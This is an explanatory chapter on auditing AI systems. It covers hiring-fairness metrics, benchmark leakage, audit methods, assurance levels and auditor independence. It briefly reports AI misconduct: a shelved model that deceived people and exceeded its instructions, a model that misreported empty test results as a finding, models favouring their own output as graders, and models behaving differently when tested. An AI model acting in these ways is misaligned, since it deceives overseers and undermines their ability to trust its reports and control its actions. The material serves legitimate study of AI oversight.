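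The employer could raise the impact ratio to 0.8 by recommending 40 people from group B, but at least 20 of them would be unsuitable. It could instead cut group A's recommendations to 25, which would leave out at least 25 suitable people. Better engineering cannot remove this conflict, so someone has to choose a measure and defend the choice.

Evaluators should check the base rates before they accept that such a conflict exists. "Suitable" usually means that a manager once gave someone in a similar position a good rating. If managers underrate group B, the 20% partly reflects their error, much as low medical costs made some of the hospital's Black patients look healthier than they were.

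### Validity and leaked answers

Validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures, so it depends on the claim as well as the test. According to Brand and Burnham, progress on the three work benchmarks should correlate with real usefulness, but even very high scores would not show that AI can take over whole jobs. In each task the model receives one prompt and produces one result, whereas an employee would ask what the client meant, take feedback and keep the company's policies in mind. A score can therefore be good evidence that a model helps with isolated tasks without showing that it could replace the person who does them.

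Leakage also threatens validity. Developers train language models on text from the internet, which may include published test questions and their answers. A model that has seen an answer in training can get the question right without having the skill. Leakage can also happen during a test if the model has web access. About 5% of GDPval's tasks assume a date that has now passed, so a model can look up what happened. One of these tasks calls for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025.

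One check is to write new tasks of the same kind, keep them private and compare the scores. Mercor, the company behind APEX-Agents, did this with an extended version of GDPval:

| Model | Public tasks | Mercor's extended version |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |

The new tasks may be harder, which would lower every score, but that wouldn't easily explain why Fable 5 was the weakest of these three on the public tasks and the strongest on the new ones. Leakage could explain it, as could training aimed at tasks that resemble the public ones. To separate these explanations, an auditor would need to search the training data for the test items and have people check whether the old and new tasks are equally difficult.

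### Tied on an index, 17 points apart at work

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied for first on it. Epoch also gave six models tasks from its staff's work and graded the output by hand. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task.

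The percentages are shares of a rubric that lists what Epoch would expect from a human employee's work. A score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), an account of the October round, explains that 65% is still a failure because a manager would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces of work. The models may also have earned their points on the easier items. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs returned nothing. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing.

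A benchmark of questions with clear right answers would probably miss that kind of mistake. Hong and colleagues found the models better at well-defined work such as coding, and worse at tasks that call for judgement or for picking up a style from examples. Many benchmarks leave out the latter because they are hard to grade automatically. Using a model as the grader does not easily solve this, because Hong and colleagues found that models preferred their own output to better human work. APEX-Agents avoids much of the problem by having its AI grader check only self-contained facts.

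The 17-point difference does not show which model is better in general, because the tasks come from one research organisation, which also wrote the rubric and did the grading. The order is reversed on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 16.4% for Fable 5.2. Kan and colleagues add that safety filters lowered both scores by blocking some tasks, and that a ranking without the affected fields would be just as defensible. A company choosing between the two models would learn more from a trial on its own work than from any of these figures. Even a realistic trial has limits, because some models behave differently when they can tell they are being tested.

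### When a result stops a release

An evaluation binds a developer when a bad result leads to a consequence the developer set beforehand. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes how a company can do this by setting risk thresholds in advance, committing to specific safeguards at each one, and preparing to pause development or deployment if those safeguards are not in place.

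OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a policy of this type. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September 2026, announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. That level required OpenAI to apply stronger safeguards, and the company launched the model later that month.

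OpenAI had planned to launch its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the launch was off, the company confirmed that it would not release the model. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking back. This was a serious fault because, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the model's main attraction was to be that it needed less human help.

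OpenAI gave up a planned product because of its own test results, but it is hard to judge how firmly the evaluation bound the company. An outsider cannot tell from "didn't quite meet the bar" where the bar was, whether OpenAI had set it before the tests, or how far short the model fell. A company that sets its own bar may also lower it for the next model if competition is closer or money is tighter.

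A company may keep using a model internally after cancelling its launch. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* places alignment testing, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, at internal deployment. Staff may give a model access to code and confidential data long before customers see it, so a threshold that applies only to public release comes too late for some risks.

When a model fails an evaluation, developers usually retrain it and test it again. If they reuse the same test cases, retraining may teach the model to pass those cases without removing the fault. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and an auditor reviewing that decision would want to know which tests were new.

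### The developers' case for testing in-house

GPT-6.1 Astra is a good example for those who think developers should do most of the testing. OpenAI's staff found the deception before the public could use the model. They could also change the model or drop it, whereas an outsider can only recommend doing so.

NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a US government agency's report on AI accountability, lists other advantages of internal evaluation. A company's own staff have access to the relevant material, and at the time internal evaluation was more mature and robust than independent evaluation. Industry groups told the agency that if companies had to publish their internal assessments, the assessments would become less thorough, because companies would stop looking for problems they would have to disclose. Resources also matter, because hand-grading like Epoch's takes much more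 work than running a standard benchmark. A frontier developer already has the computers, the staff and every version of the model.

These are strong arguments for testing early and inside the company, but NTIA concluded that such testing is probably not enough, because people who evaluate their own work may be more forgiving and management needs an independent check on its assessments. The agency also noted that how much an internal evaluation achieves depends partly on how much management cares about it. Staff may be franker when nobody outside will read their report, but then outsiders can't know what it says.

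### What an audit adds

An audit applies criteria that the developer does not control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties under the EU's AI Act, describes the Preparedness Framework as OpenAI's own approach, which the company will continue to "evolve". Revising a policy as the science improves is reasonable, but it also lets the company change the standard by which it is evaluated. An auditor with a fixed outside standard would at least notice the change.

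The auditor also examines the evaluation itself. In the hiring example, the auditor would ask for the error rate in each group and the reason the company chose one fairness measure over another. For a language model, the auditor could regrade a sample of answers, look for leaked test items, and confirm that the developer released the same version it tested. NTIA recommends that audits cover whether a system suits the setting where people will use it. It also recommends that auditors check that someone inside the company with enough authority, and no direct part in building the system, reviews it. A developer's evaluators could make all these checks themselves, but they would be assessing their own work.

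Finally, the auditee has to answer for the result, whereas a company can file away an internal test without anyone outside knowing.

Some arrangements fall between a developer's own evaluation and an audit. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from a secure environment on its premises. This could give outsiders some of the early access and inside knowledge that developers cite as reasons to do the testing themselves. The protocols cover scope, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Whether the work amounts to an audit depends on whose criteria the assessors apply and on what OpenAI must do if they find that a model fails.

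## Scope, criteria and steps of an audit

Much of an audit's value depends on the target and criteria that the auditor and the company agree on before testing starts, and on what they agree the company must do if the system fails. They should define the target precisely by specifying the version of the system, the setting, and whether the system includes the people who operate it.

### Five steps and the documents they produce

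SMACTR, the internal audit procedure that Raji and colleagues published in 2020, takes its name from its five steps: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Each step produces documents for the next.

| Step | What the auditors do | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Compare the planned product with the company's AI principles and ask whom it could harm | Ethical review of the intended use; social impact assessment |
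| Mapping | Find out who builds the system and whom it affects, and interview the builders | Stakeholder map; interview transcripts; failure analysis |
| Artifact collection | Gather the development records and note what is missing | Audit checklist; model cards; datasheets |
| Testing | Review the records and try to make the system fail | Test results; chart of ethical risks |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the expectations and propose changes | Plan for repairs; design history file; summary report |

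The failure analysis, in full "failure modes and effects analysis", comes from safety engineering. The auditors list the ways each part of the system could fail, with the consequences, likelihood and severity of each failure. For a game-based hiring tool, one entry might be that an applicant with a hand injury plays slowly, gets a low score and loses an interview. The testers then know to look for this problem, and the auditors rank the testers' findings by likelihood and severity in the chart of ethical risks. The design history file, an idea from medical devices, keeps all these documents together so that a later reader can trace a finding to its source.

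SMACTR is good at finding problems that no written rule covers, but weaker at giving outsiders a verdict. This is because its expectations come largely from the company's own principles, and a tester can't tell from a principle such as "avoid unfair bias" whether an impact ratio of 0.78 is acceptable.

### Breaking a rule into conditions

In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) argue that outsiders can act on an audit only if it has a definite outcome, such as pass or fail. They propose the criterion audit, in which an independent auditor determines whether a system meets the requirements of a law or another stated standard. They all worked at BABL AI, a firm that performs such audits, so they know the practical problems and have a commercial interest in the method.

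The auditor first needs audit criteria, the checkable conditions a system must meet to pass. Each condition has to be one on which an auditor can reach an unambiguous opinion from evidence that is actually obtainable. The system must meet all of them:

pass = C₁ and C₂ and … and Cₙ

A strong result on one condition therefore can't make up for a failure on another, as it could if the auditor averaged the scores.

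The audit then has five steps. First, the auditor learns how the system works through a questionnaire or interviews. Second, the company submits evidence for each condition, and the auditor forms an initial opinion. Third, the auditor checks whether the evidence is true, for example by watching staff repeat a calculation or by reading message logs. Fourth, the auditor publishes a report with a verdict on every condition and an overall outcome. Fifth, the auditor issues a certificate recording that outcome.

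Lam and colleagues recommend audits in which the company runs the tests and the auditor checks them. This is cheaper when a company has dozens or hundreds of algorithms. They also argue that auditors who run tests themselves lack the distance to judge how good those tests are. But they concede that direct testing may better protect against rubber-stamping. The Northeastern team, for instance, could not have learned from paperwork alone how the pymetrics checks handled doctored data. Auditors can combine the approaches by reviewing most of the company's tests and rerunning the most important ones.

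### One duty in a hiring law, from text to verdict

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires an independent bias audit of automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. Lam and colleagues turned the law into 14 conditions. Eight concern the statistics, three concern whether somebody in the company is responsible for the risk of bias, and three concern whether the company has assessed that risk. The law explicitly requires only the statistics. Lam and colleagues added the other six conditions because they think an auditor cannot judge whether the statistics are reliable without knowing how the company manages bias.

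The law requires the results to include impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. Someone has to decide what counts as being selected before these ratios can be calculated. One of the 14 conditions is that the company clearly defines a positive outcome, and a more detailed requirement under it is that the company justifies its choice.

Suppose a tool scores 400 men and 400 women. It marks everyone above a cut-off as "suitable" and lists applicants by score, with 100 names on the first page. The employer counts "suitable" as the positive outcome and submits the ratio in the first row:

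| Positive outcome | Men | Women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked "suitable" | 240 of 400 (60%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 0.83 |
| Listed on the first page | 60 of 400 (15%) | 40 of 400 (10%) | 0.67 |

The employer's own risk assessment mentions that recruiters seldom look past the first page. Lam and colleagues use this hazard to explain why the person who reads the risk assessment should talk to the person who checks the statistics. The auditor asks for the recruiters' records, finds that nearly everyone they contacted was on the first page, and calculates the second row. A standard test shows whether chance could explain the difference between the two rates:

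z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates for men and women, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the combined rate, 12.5%. The result is 0.05 / 0.0234 = 2.1. If men and women had the same chance of reaching the first page, a gap this large in either direction would occur about 3% of the time.

The employer does not meet this condition. It defined its positive outcome clearly but can't justify it, because being marked "suitable" makes little difference to an applicant on page four. Since a system must meet every condition, the employer fails the audit.

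The employer can correct this by publishing the ratio of 0.67. The law requires employers to disclose the ratio but sets no minimum, so none of the 14 conditions does either. A tool can therefore pass its bias audit with a ratio well below the four-fifths threshold. Anyone who reads that a tool passed needs to know what the conditions were.

### Audits that complied and still fell short

Badly written criteria can make audit washing possible. Jin and colleagues studied this risk in software that American crime laboratories use to analyse DNA. A sample from a crime scene often contains DNA from several people, and the software calculates how strongly it points to a suspect:

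LR = P(DNA evidence | the suspect contributed) / P(DNA evidence | the suspect did not)

This number, the likelihood ratio, may be presented to a jury. It depends partly on the laboratory's analyst, who has to tell the software how many people's DNA the sample seems to contain.

A laboratory must test the software before using it in criminal cases and establish the kinds of sample for which it works acceptably. In two federal cases, *Ortiz* and *Johnston*, the courts excluded results because the samples fell outside those limits. The usual standard for the tests is ASB 018, published in 2020 by a body of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences. In another case, *Anderson*, the court treated compliance with such standards as a reason to admit the evidence.

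Jin and colleagues took five public test reports, more than 280 pages in all, on versions of a program called STRmix. They extracted every requirement in the standard that contained the word "shall", gave each its most lenient reading and looked for a passage in each report that could satisfy it. All five audits could count as compliant. The researchers then worked out what the standard was meant to achieve at each stage of an audit, and compared that with what the laboratories had done:

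| Stage | Aim | What the reports showed |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Test the software together with its user | Two laboratories entered the true number of contributors in place of an analyst's estimate |
| Criteria | Define acceptable performance in advance | Laboratories used words such as "high" and "close", often without a figure |
| Testing | Cover varied samples, with enough of each | All five measured accuracy only on samples from one person, the easiest kind |
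| Judgement | Decide which results are unacceptable and limit use accordingly | No laboratory called a failure unacceptable or ruled out a type of sample because of one |
| Reporting | Let outsiders check the work | Reports often left out the range of samples or the exact results |

The analyst's estimate of how many people contributed to a sample matters a great deal. In one New York audit, analysts underestimated this number in 25 of 40 five-person samples, and some of the software's wrong answers came from those samples. The New York laboratory also wrote that a trained analyst would notice and correct certain other errors, but it had not tested this. In Maryland, the software missed true contributors in up to 16% of comparisons and wrongly implicated others in up to 1.3%. The laboratory there described this performance as "expected", although it had never set out a performance standard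 in advance.

Jin and colleagues trace these gaps to the wording of the standard. A laboratory must "address" accuracy and "consider" the effect of a wrong estimate, but it can do either with very little testing. Accuracy and user input also appear in separate requirements, so a laboratory can satisfy both without measuring how often its analysts' mistakes produce a wrong result. The standard's definition of validation includes "predetermined specifications", but the standard doesn't require a laboratory to write any.

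The study shows what the standard's wording permits, but not how common such audits are. It covers five of perhaps a hundred reports on the same program, and only the Maryland report claims to comply with the standard. An official assessor might also read the requirements more strictly. Three of the audits were finished before the standard existed, which suggests that laboratories could meet it without changing what they already did.

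Writers of standards can avoid much of this by specifying who must act, the least they must do and the steps that have to come first, as Jin and colleagues recommend. The requirement to "consider" wrong estimates could become:

- Before testing, the laboratory writes down the types of sample it accepts and the highest error rate it will tolerate for each.
- Its own analysts estimate the number of contributors in every test sample.
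- The laboratory does not use the software on any type of sample whose error rate exceeds the limit.

This version makes it possible for a laboratory to fail but still lets each one choose its own limits, which responds to critics' worry that detailed standards leave auditors no room for judgement. One of the 14 hiring conditions is also open to interpretation. It calls for "appropriate evaluation of relevant risks", and two auditors could easily disagree about what is appropriate unless the detailed requirements beneath it define the term.

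### What the ISO/IEC standards certify

Companies that want a recognised certificate often turn to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to control its work on AI. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, audit itself, have its managers review the results and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists controls on matters such as data and documentation, and the organisation must justify any it leaves out.

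The standard does not set a minimum level of accuracy, fairness or safety for systems. The developer of the hospital software could have held a certificate even though its product predicted cost instead of illness, provided it had assessed and documented its risks as required. The organisation also decides which of its activities the certificate covers, so a customer should check that the product on offer is included.

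ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, applies to the bodies that issue these certificates. It adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for certifiers, including what their auditors must know and how they calculate audit time. This should make it harder for someone with no knowledge of AI to certify a company. But the standard contains no tests for models, and the certificates still cover a company's management rather than its products.

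Some newer proposals try to cover both management and results. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes a table of who is responsible for what at each stage, interview questions for each of those people, and a scheme for grading both the team's process and the quality of its results.

### The model and the organisation around it

A test of the model alone can be accurate and still mislead, because the danger may lie in another part of the system. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. Crime laboratories made this error when they tested the DNA software without its users. An auditor would make it too by checking the hiring tool's scores but not the page on which recruiters see them.

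For frontier models, Brundage and colleagues argue that risk comes from the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and how the company governs itself. For example, a chatbot may refuse every request for help with a cyberattack, but if the company secures the model's weights poorly, a thief can copy them and train the refusals away. Tests of the chatbot's answers would not reveal this weakness, or any harm from a model that the company uses internally and never releases.

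The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of leading developers, describes more limited jobs for outsiders. They may test a model's safety by a different method to check the developer's conclusions, or supply expertise and staff that the developer lacks. This helps establish whether a test result is right, but it can't show whether the company would have acted on an unfavorable one.

In an audit of the whole organisation, an auditor with access to OpenAI's governance records could check, for example, whether the company had set its threshold for GPT-6.1 Astra before the tests. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour of the system, theft or tampering, and social effects such as addiction to AI. For each, the auditor would check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry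 best practice.

Conclusions about an organisation are harder to check than an impact ratio, and a company with excellent committees may still have a poor product, so audits of the organisation and of the product work best together. Brundage and colleagues accept that a single audit may concentrate on one area, as long as audits in general cover them all. For a small firm with one hiring tool, the organisational part can be short. Lam and colleagues use only three conditions, one of which includes a detailed requirement that the person responsible for bias has real influence over changes to the product.

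### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion on very different evidence. An assurance level indicates how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, given what the auditors checked and what they took on trust. Financial auditors state whether they offer "limited" or "reasonable" assurance, and Lam and colleagues suggest that AI auditors do the same. Brundage and colleagues propose a finer scale for frontier companies, the AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

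| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | What the conclusion covers | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of the information the company supplies | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best of current practice; recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Less of what the company states, thanks to more non-public information | Also risks across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
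| AAL-3 | Less again, though serious deception remains possible | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Nothing that could conceal a serious deception | The same full range | Not yet feasible |

The obstacles to AAL-3 and AAL-4 are technical and organisational. To rule out serious deception, an auditor would have to be sure, for instance, that the company had not secretly trained a dangerous model. That probably means accounting for how the company used its computers, as well as reading the documents it provides. Brundage and colleagues recommend research and early trials to make such checks possible.

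The level describes the evidence, not the company's performance. An AAL-2 audit that finds serious faults is a worse result for the company than a clean AAL-1 audit, but readers can rely on it more. Many existing assessments presumably fall below AAL-1, since that level represents the best current practice. Brundage and colleagues note that most existing assessments use only public information and products.

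### Principles for outside assessment

The assurance levels are one of eight principles in the paper:

| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Scope of risks | Cover all four kinds of risk |
| Organisational perspective | Examine the company's practices as a whole |
| Levels of assurance | State how much confidence the findings deserve |
| Access | Give auditors deep but secure access to non-public information |
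| Continuous monitoring | Update findings as systems change |
| Independent experts | Keep auditors free of commercial and political influence |
| Rigour | Follow a standard process, but let auditors choose methods and criteria |
| Clarity | Report scope, reasoning and conclusions in a standard form |

The principle of rigour conflicts with the criterion audit over how audit criteria are set and disclosed. Lam and colleagues want standard criteria that anyone can read, so that readers can understand a verdict and compare it with others. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define their own criteria and protect them from gaming, since a company that knows exactly what an auditor will measure can prepare for it. Auditors can largely meet both demands by publishing the conditions and keeping the test cases secret.

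In September 2026, two other organisations described what outside assessment should look like. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American civil liberties group, looks beyond frontier companies to systems ranging from simple ones with one well-defined use to complex general ones. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed scheme could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Three days later, more than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about outside evaluators who work inside frontier companies.

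All three agree that a narrow scope is dangerous. CDT, for example, thinks New York's hiring law was probably too narrow to change much of what employers do. The letter, like Brundage and colleagues, calls for scrutiny of a company's training, deployment and oversight as well as its models. Both insist on independent assessors.

Brundage and colleagues differ from the AI Evaluator Forum on what to do when experts disagree. They suggest that auditing organisations team up when one lacks the necessary expertise. The Forum wants companies to bring in several organisations, partly for their differing viewpoints, and to encourage them to disclose where their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of the company's staff. Disclosing these differences helps readers judge how certain the findings are, but may be less useful to a regulator who needs a yes or no.

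The eight principles centre on safety and security, so CDT's concern about neglected harms may apply to them. They would cover discrimination by a frontier model only if it counted as "unintended behaviour", one of the four kinds of risk. An auditor who read that category narrowly could examine all four and never check whether the model ranks women's job applications below men's.

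## Who audits, who pays and how independence is protected

Two auditors can apply the same criteria and still reach different verdicts if one hopes for another contract from the auditee. People therefore classify audits by the auditor's relationship to the developer. The developer's own staff carry out a first-party audit, a customer or hired contractor carries out a second-party audit, and someone independent of the developer carries out a third-party audit. Firms hired by the auditee often call their work third-party, so it helps to check who paid for the audit.

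### Eight kinds of auditor

| Auditor | What it can usually see | What it cannot say | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Code, data, colleagues and unreleased systems | Anything the employer wants to keep private | The developer |
| Hired audit firm | Whatever the contract allows | Whatever the contract makes confidential | Usually the auditee |
| Accounting firm | Records, controls and staff | Client secrets | Usually the auditee |
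| Non-profit evaluator | Anything from the public product to internal documents | What the company redacts | Donors, though companies often give free use of their models |
| Government institute | Some models before release | Security-sensitive results and company secrets | Taxpayers |
| Academics | Outputs, and sometimes code and data | What an access agreement rules out | Universities, grants and sometimes the auditee |
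| Journalists | Outputs, public records and leaks | What would expose a source | Readers, advertisers and donors |
| Users | Their own results | Whether their own case is typical | Nobody |

Internal auditors may see more of a system than anyone else, but their employer can dismiss them. In September 2020, Twitter users noticed that when the site cropped photographs, it often kept a White face and cut out a Black one. The users had only their own posts as evidence, while Twitter's internal ethics team had the model and could test it on many pairs of pictures. In 2021 the team reported a 4% departure from demographic parity in favour of White people and an 8% departure in favour of women, and the company began to phase out automatic cropping. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, he dismissed most of the team.

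Journalists are in nearly the opposite position. In 2016, reporters at ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, used a public records request to obtain risk scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. The scores came from COMPAS, commercial software that courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. The reporters compared the scores with later arrests and found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had rated Black people as higher-risk nearly twice as often as White people. They never saw the formula, but no contract limited what they could print.

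Companies hire BABL AI, whose staff devised the criterion audit, as an auditor. EY, an accounting firm, has audited Google's services under the EU's Digital Services Act, which makes the largest online platforms pay for a yearly independent audit. Accountants have long checked whether companies follow their own procedures, but they have less experience testing models. Companies can also hire academics. For example, pymetrics paid for the Northeastern team's audit and agreed to let the team see its code and data.

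Government institutes depend on developers' cooperation for access to models. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart were able to test a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024 because Anthropic chose to give them access.

METR is a non-profit that studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. METR says it is funded mainly by donations and has taken no money from AI companies. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier companies, but it accepts large numbers of free tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, acknowledges that the organisation is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

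### When the auditee chooses and pays

A company that chooses its auditor can look for one with a record of mild reports. Auditors know this, and one who wants to keep the client may, without being asked, accept a narrow scope or describe a serious fault as an area for improvement.

In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Andersen approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt, and Enron collapsed in 2001. AI companies have more control over their assessors than Enron had, because most assessments are voluntary. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also influence the timing and scope of an assessment and whether anyone publishes the result.

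The voluntary accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed in September 2026 may not change this. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Anthropic says the companies pledged to "partner with" independent external auditors or evaluators, which appears to leave each company free to pick its own.

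These conditions make audit washing easy, even when the auditor is honest. In January 2021, HireVue, which sells video interviews and assessments to employers, announced that an audit had found its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. HireVue had commissioned the audit from ORCAA, a firm founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, read the report and objected that the audit covered one narrow use. It did not examine HireVue's facial analysis, which critics had attacked and the company said it had dropped. ORCAA may have answered the question it was hired to answer well, but employers who read only the announcement could easily assume the audit covered all the company's products.

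A company can get a similar benefit from just working with a respected evaluator. METR has tried to prevent this by explaining, in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Anyone who sees the phrase "independently audited" should look for the full report, its scope, who chose the auditor, and something the company changed as a result.

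### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether payment corrupts audits comes from pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state requires many polluting plants to submit yearly reports by private environmental auditors, and each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test another system, and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

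The experiment lasted two years and covered 473 plants. The economists left 240 under the old system and moved 233, chosen at random, to a new one with these rules:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fee, which was high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
- Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements at randomly chosen plants soon after the auditor's visit. These were the back-checks.
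- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

Engineers also took readings at plants under the old system, so the economists could check the auditors' reports there. The auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the engineers' readings showed that 59% did. Many of the false reports gave a number just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors knew what result the plant needed.

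Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and the difference held when the economists compared reports by the same auditor, so the auditors already knew how to measure pollution under the old rules.

The new audit system also reduced the plants' pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

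### From smokestacks to software

The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much each one achieved. A reform that moved payment to a central fund but omitted the back-checks might be much less effective. This matters for AI because proposals for new payment models are more common than proposals to repeat a sample of audits.

Back-checks also work only when there is a correct result to check against. An engineer can put a probe in a chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. But in the hiring example with 800 applicants, two honest auditors could report impact ratios of 0.83 and 0.67 because they defined "selected" differently. A back-check there would catch a false report only if the audit criteria had already defined the term. For language models, the second auditor would also need a saved copy of the version the first one tested.

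The hiring tools covered by New York's law are probably the closest match. Many employers need the same calculation every year, and several firms can do it. The city could charge a fixed fee, assign the auditors and have a second firm recalculate a random sample of the ratios from the applicants' records. Frontier AI has a handful of companies and very few qualified assessors, so random assignment would repeatedly pair the same companies and assessors. Companies might also object, with some reason, to letting an assessor they did not choose see their most valuable secrets.

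The largest difference may be that Gujarat's regulator received the reports and had the power to close a plant. Managers presumably cut pollution because an honest report could now lead the regulator to act against them. If no body can act on the findings, reforming the auditors' incentives might make the reports more accurate but leave the systems unchanged.

### Rules for auditors, and a body to audit them

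Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships with the companies they examine. Disclosure lets readers take a conflict of interest into account, though it doesn't remove the conflict. Auditors should also disclose free tokens, because an evaluator that couldn't afford to test a model without them depends on the developer even if it receives no money.

They also propose cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between industry and audit roles. An auditor who hopes to join the company has a reason to be lenient, and one who recently left it may end up judging their own work. But a long cooling-off period would exclude many of the few people who understand frontier models.

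The paper calls for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on auditees. METR relies on donations, which remove the fee but can stop and expose the auditor to donors' priorities. Taxes are steadier but make the auditor dependent on a government. A levy on developers, paid into a central fund, would be closest to the Gujarat design. Insurers are another possible source of money, since they need to know how risky an AI system is if they have to pay for the damage it causes.

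Brundage and colleagues suggest standard terms of engagement to stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor. Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework goes further by calling for evaluators without financial ties to the developer and a system that rates and assigns them, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Assigning evaluators would take the choice of auditor away from the developer, which changing who pays would not do.

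Accreditation would let customers tell a competent auditor from an incompetent one. Brundage and colleagues propose a programme with several tiers and special endorsements for particular fields. The British government considered the idea and decided that it was too early. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* distinguishes three approaches:

| Approach | What someone checks | The government's view in September 2025 |
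|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | A person's skills and conduct | The most promising in the near term, starting perhaps with AI auditors |
| Process certification | One procedure, such as a bias audit | Too early, because best practice is still changing |
| Accreditation | Whether a firm is competent, impartial and consistent | Too early, because the firms offer such different services |

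The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) begins with a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the skills auditors need. This caution is reasonable, because buyers would trust an official badge even if it were based on poor standards, and that would make audit washing easier.

Accreditation shows that an auditor is able to do good work, but it doesn't show that a particular audit was done well. After Enron, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects accounting firms' audits of listed companies and can punish the firms. Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit "auditor of auditors" for AI. The government would have final approval of its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. A state register of auditors would be a much weaker check unless someone also inspected their work. Such inspections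 could serve the same purpose for AI audits as the back-checks did in Gujarat.

Several of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that already assess frontier models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Those organisations stand to gain if companies have to buy more audits, but they would also have to submit to the new oversight body.

### Too few people who can do the work

The British market for AI assurance, a broader field than auditing, employed an estimated 12,500 people across more than 524 companies, according to the UK government's roadmap. Independent providers were a fairly small part of the market and reported trouble finding staff. An auditor may need to know machine learning, law, governance and technical standards, but nobody has settled which combination is essential. Certificates in the field exist, but no organisation accredited by the UK's national accreditation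 service issues them.

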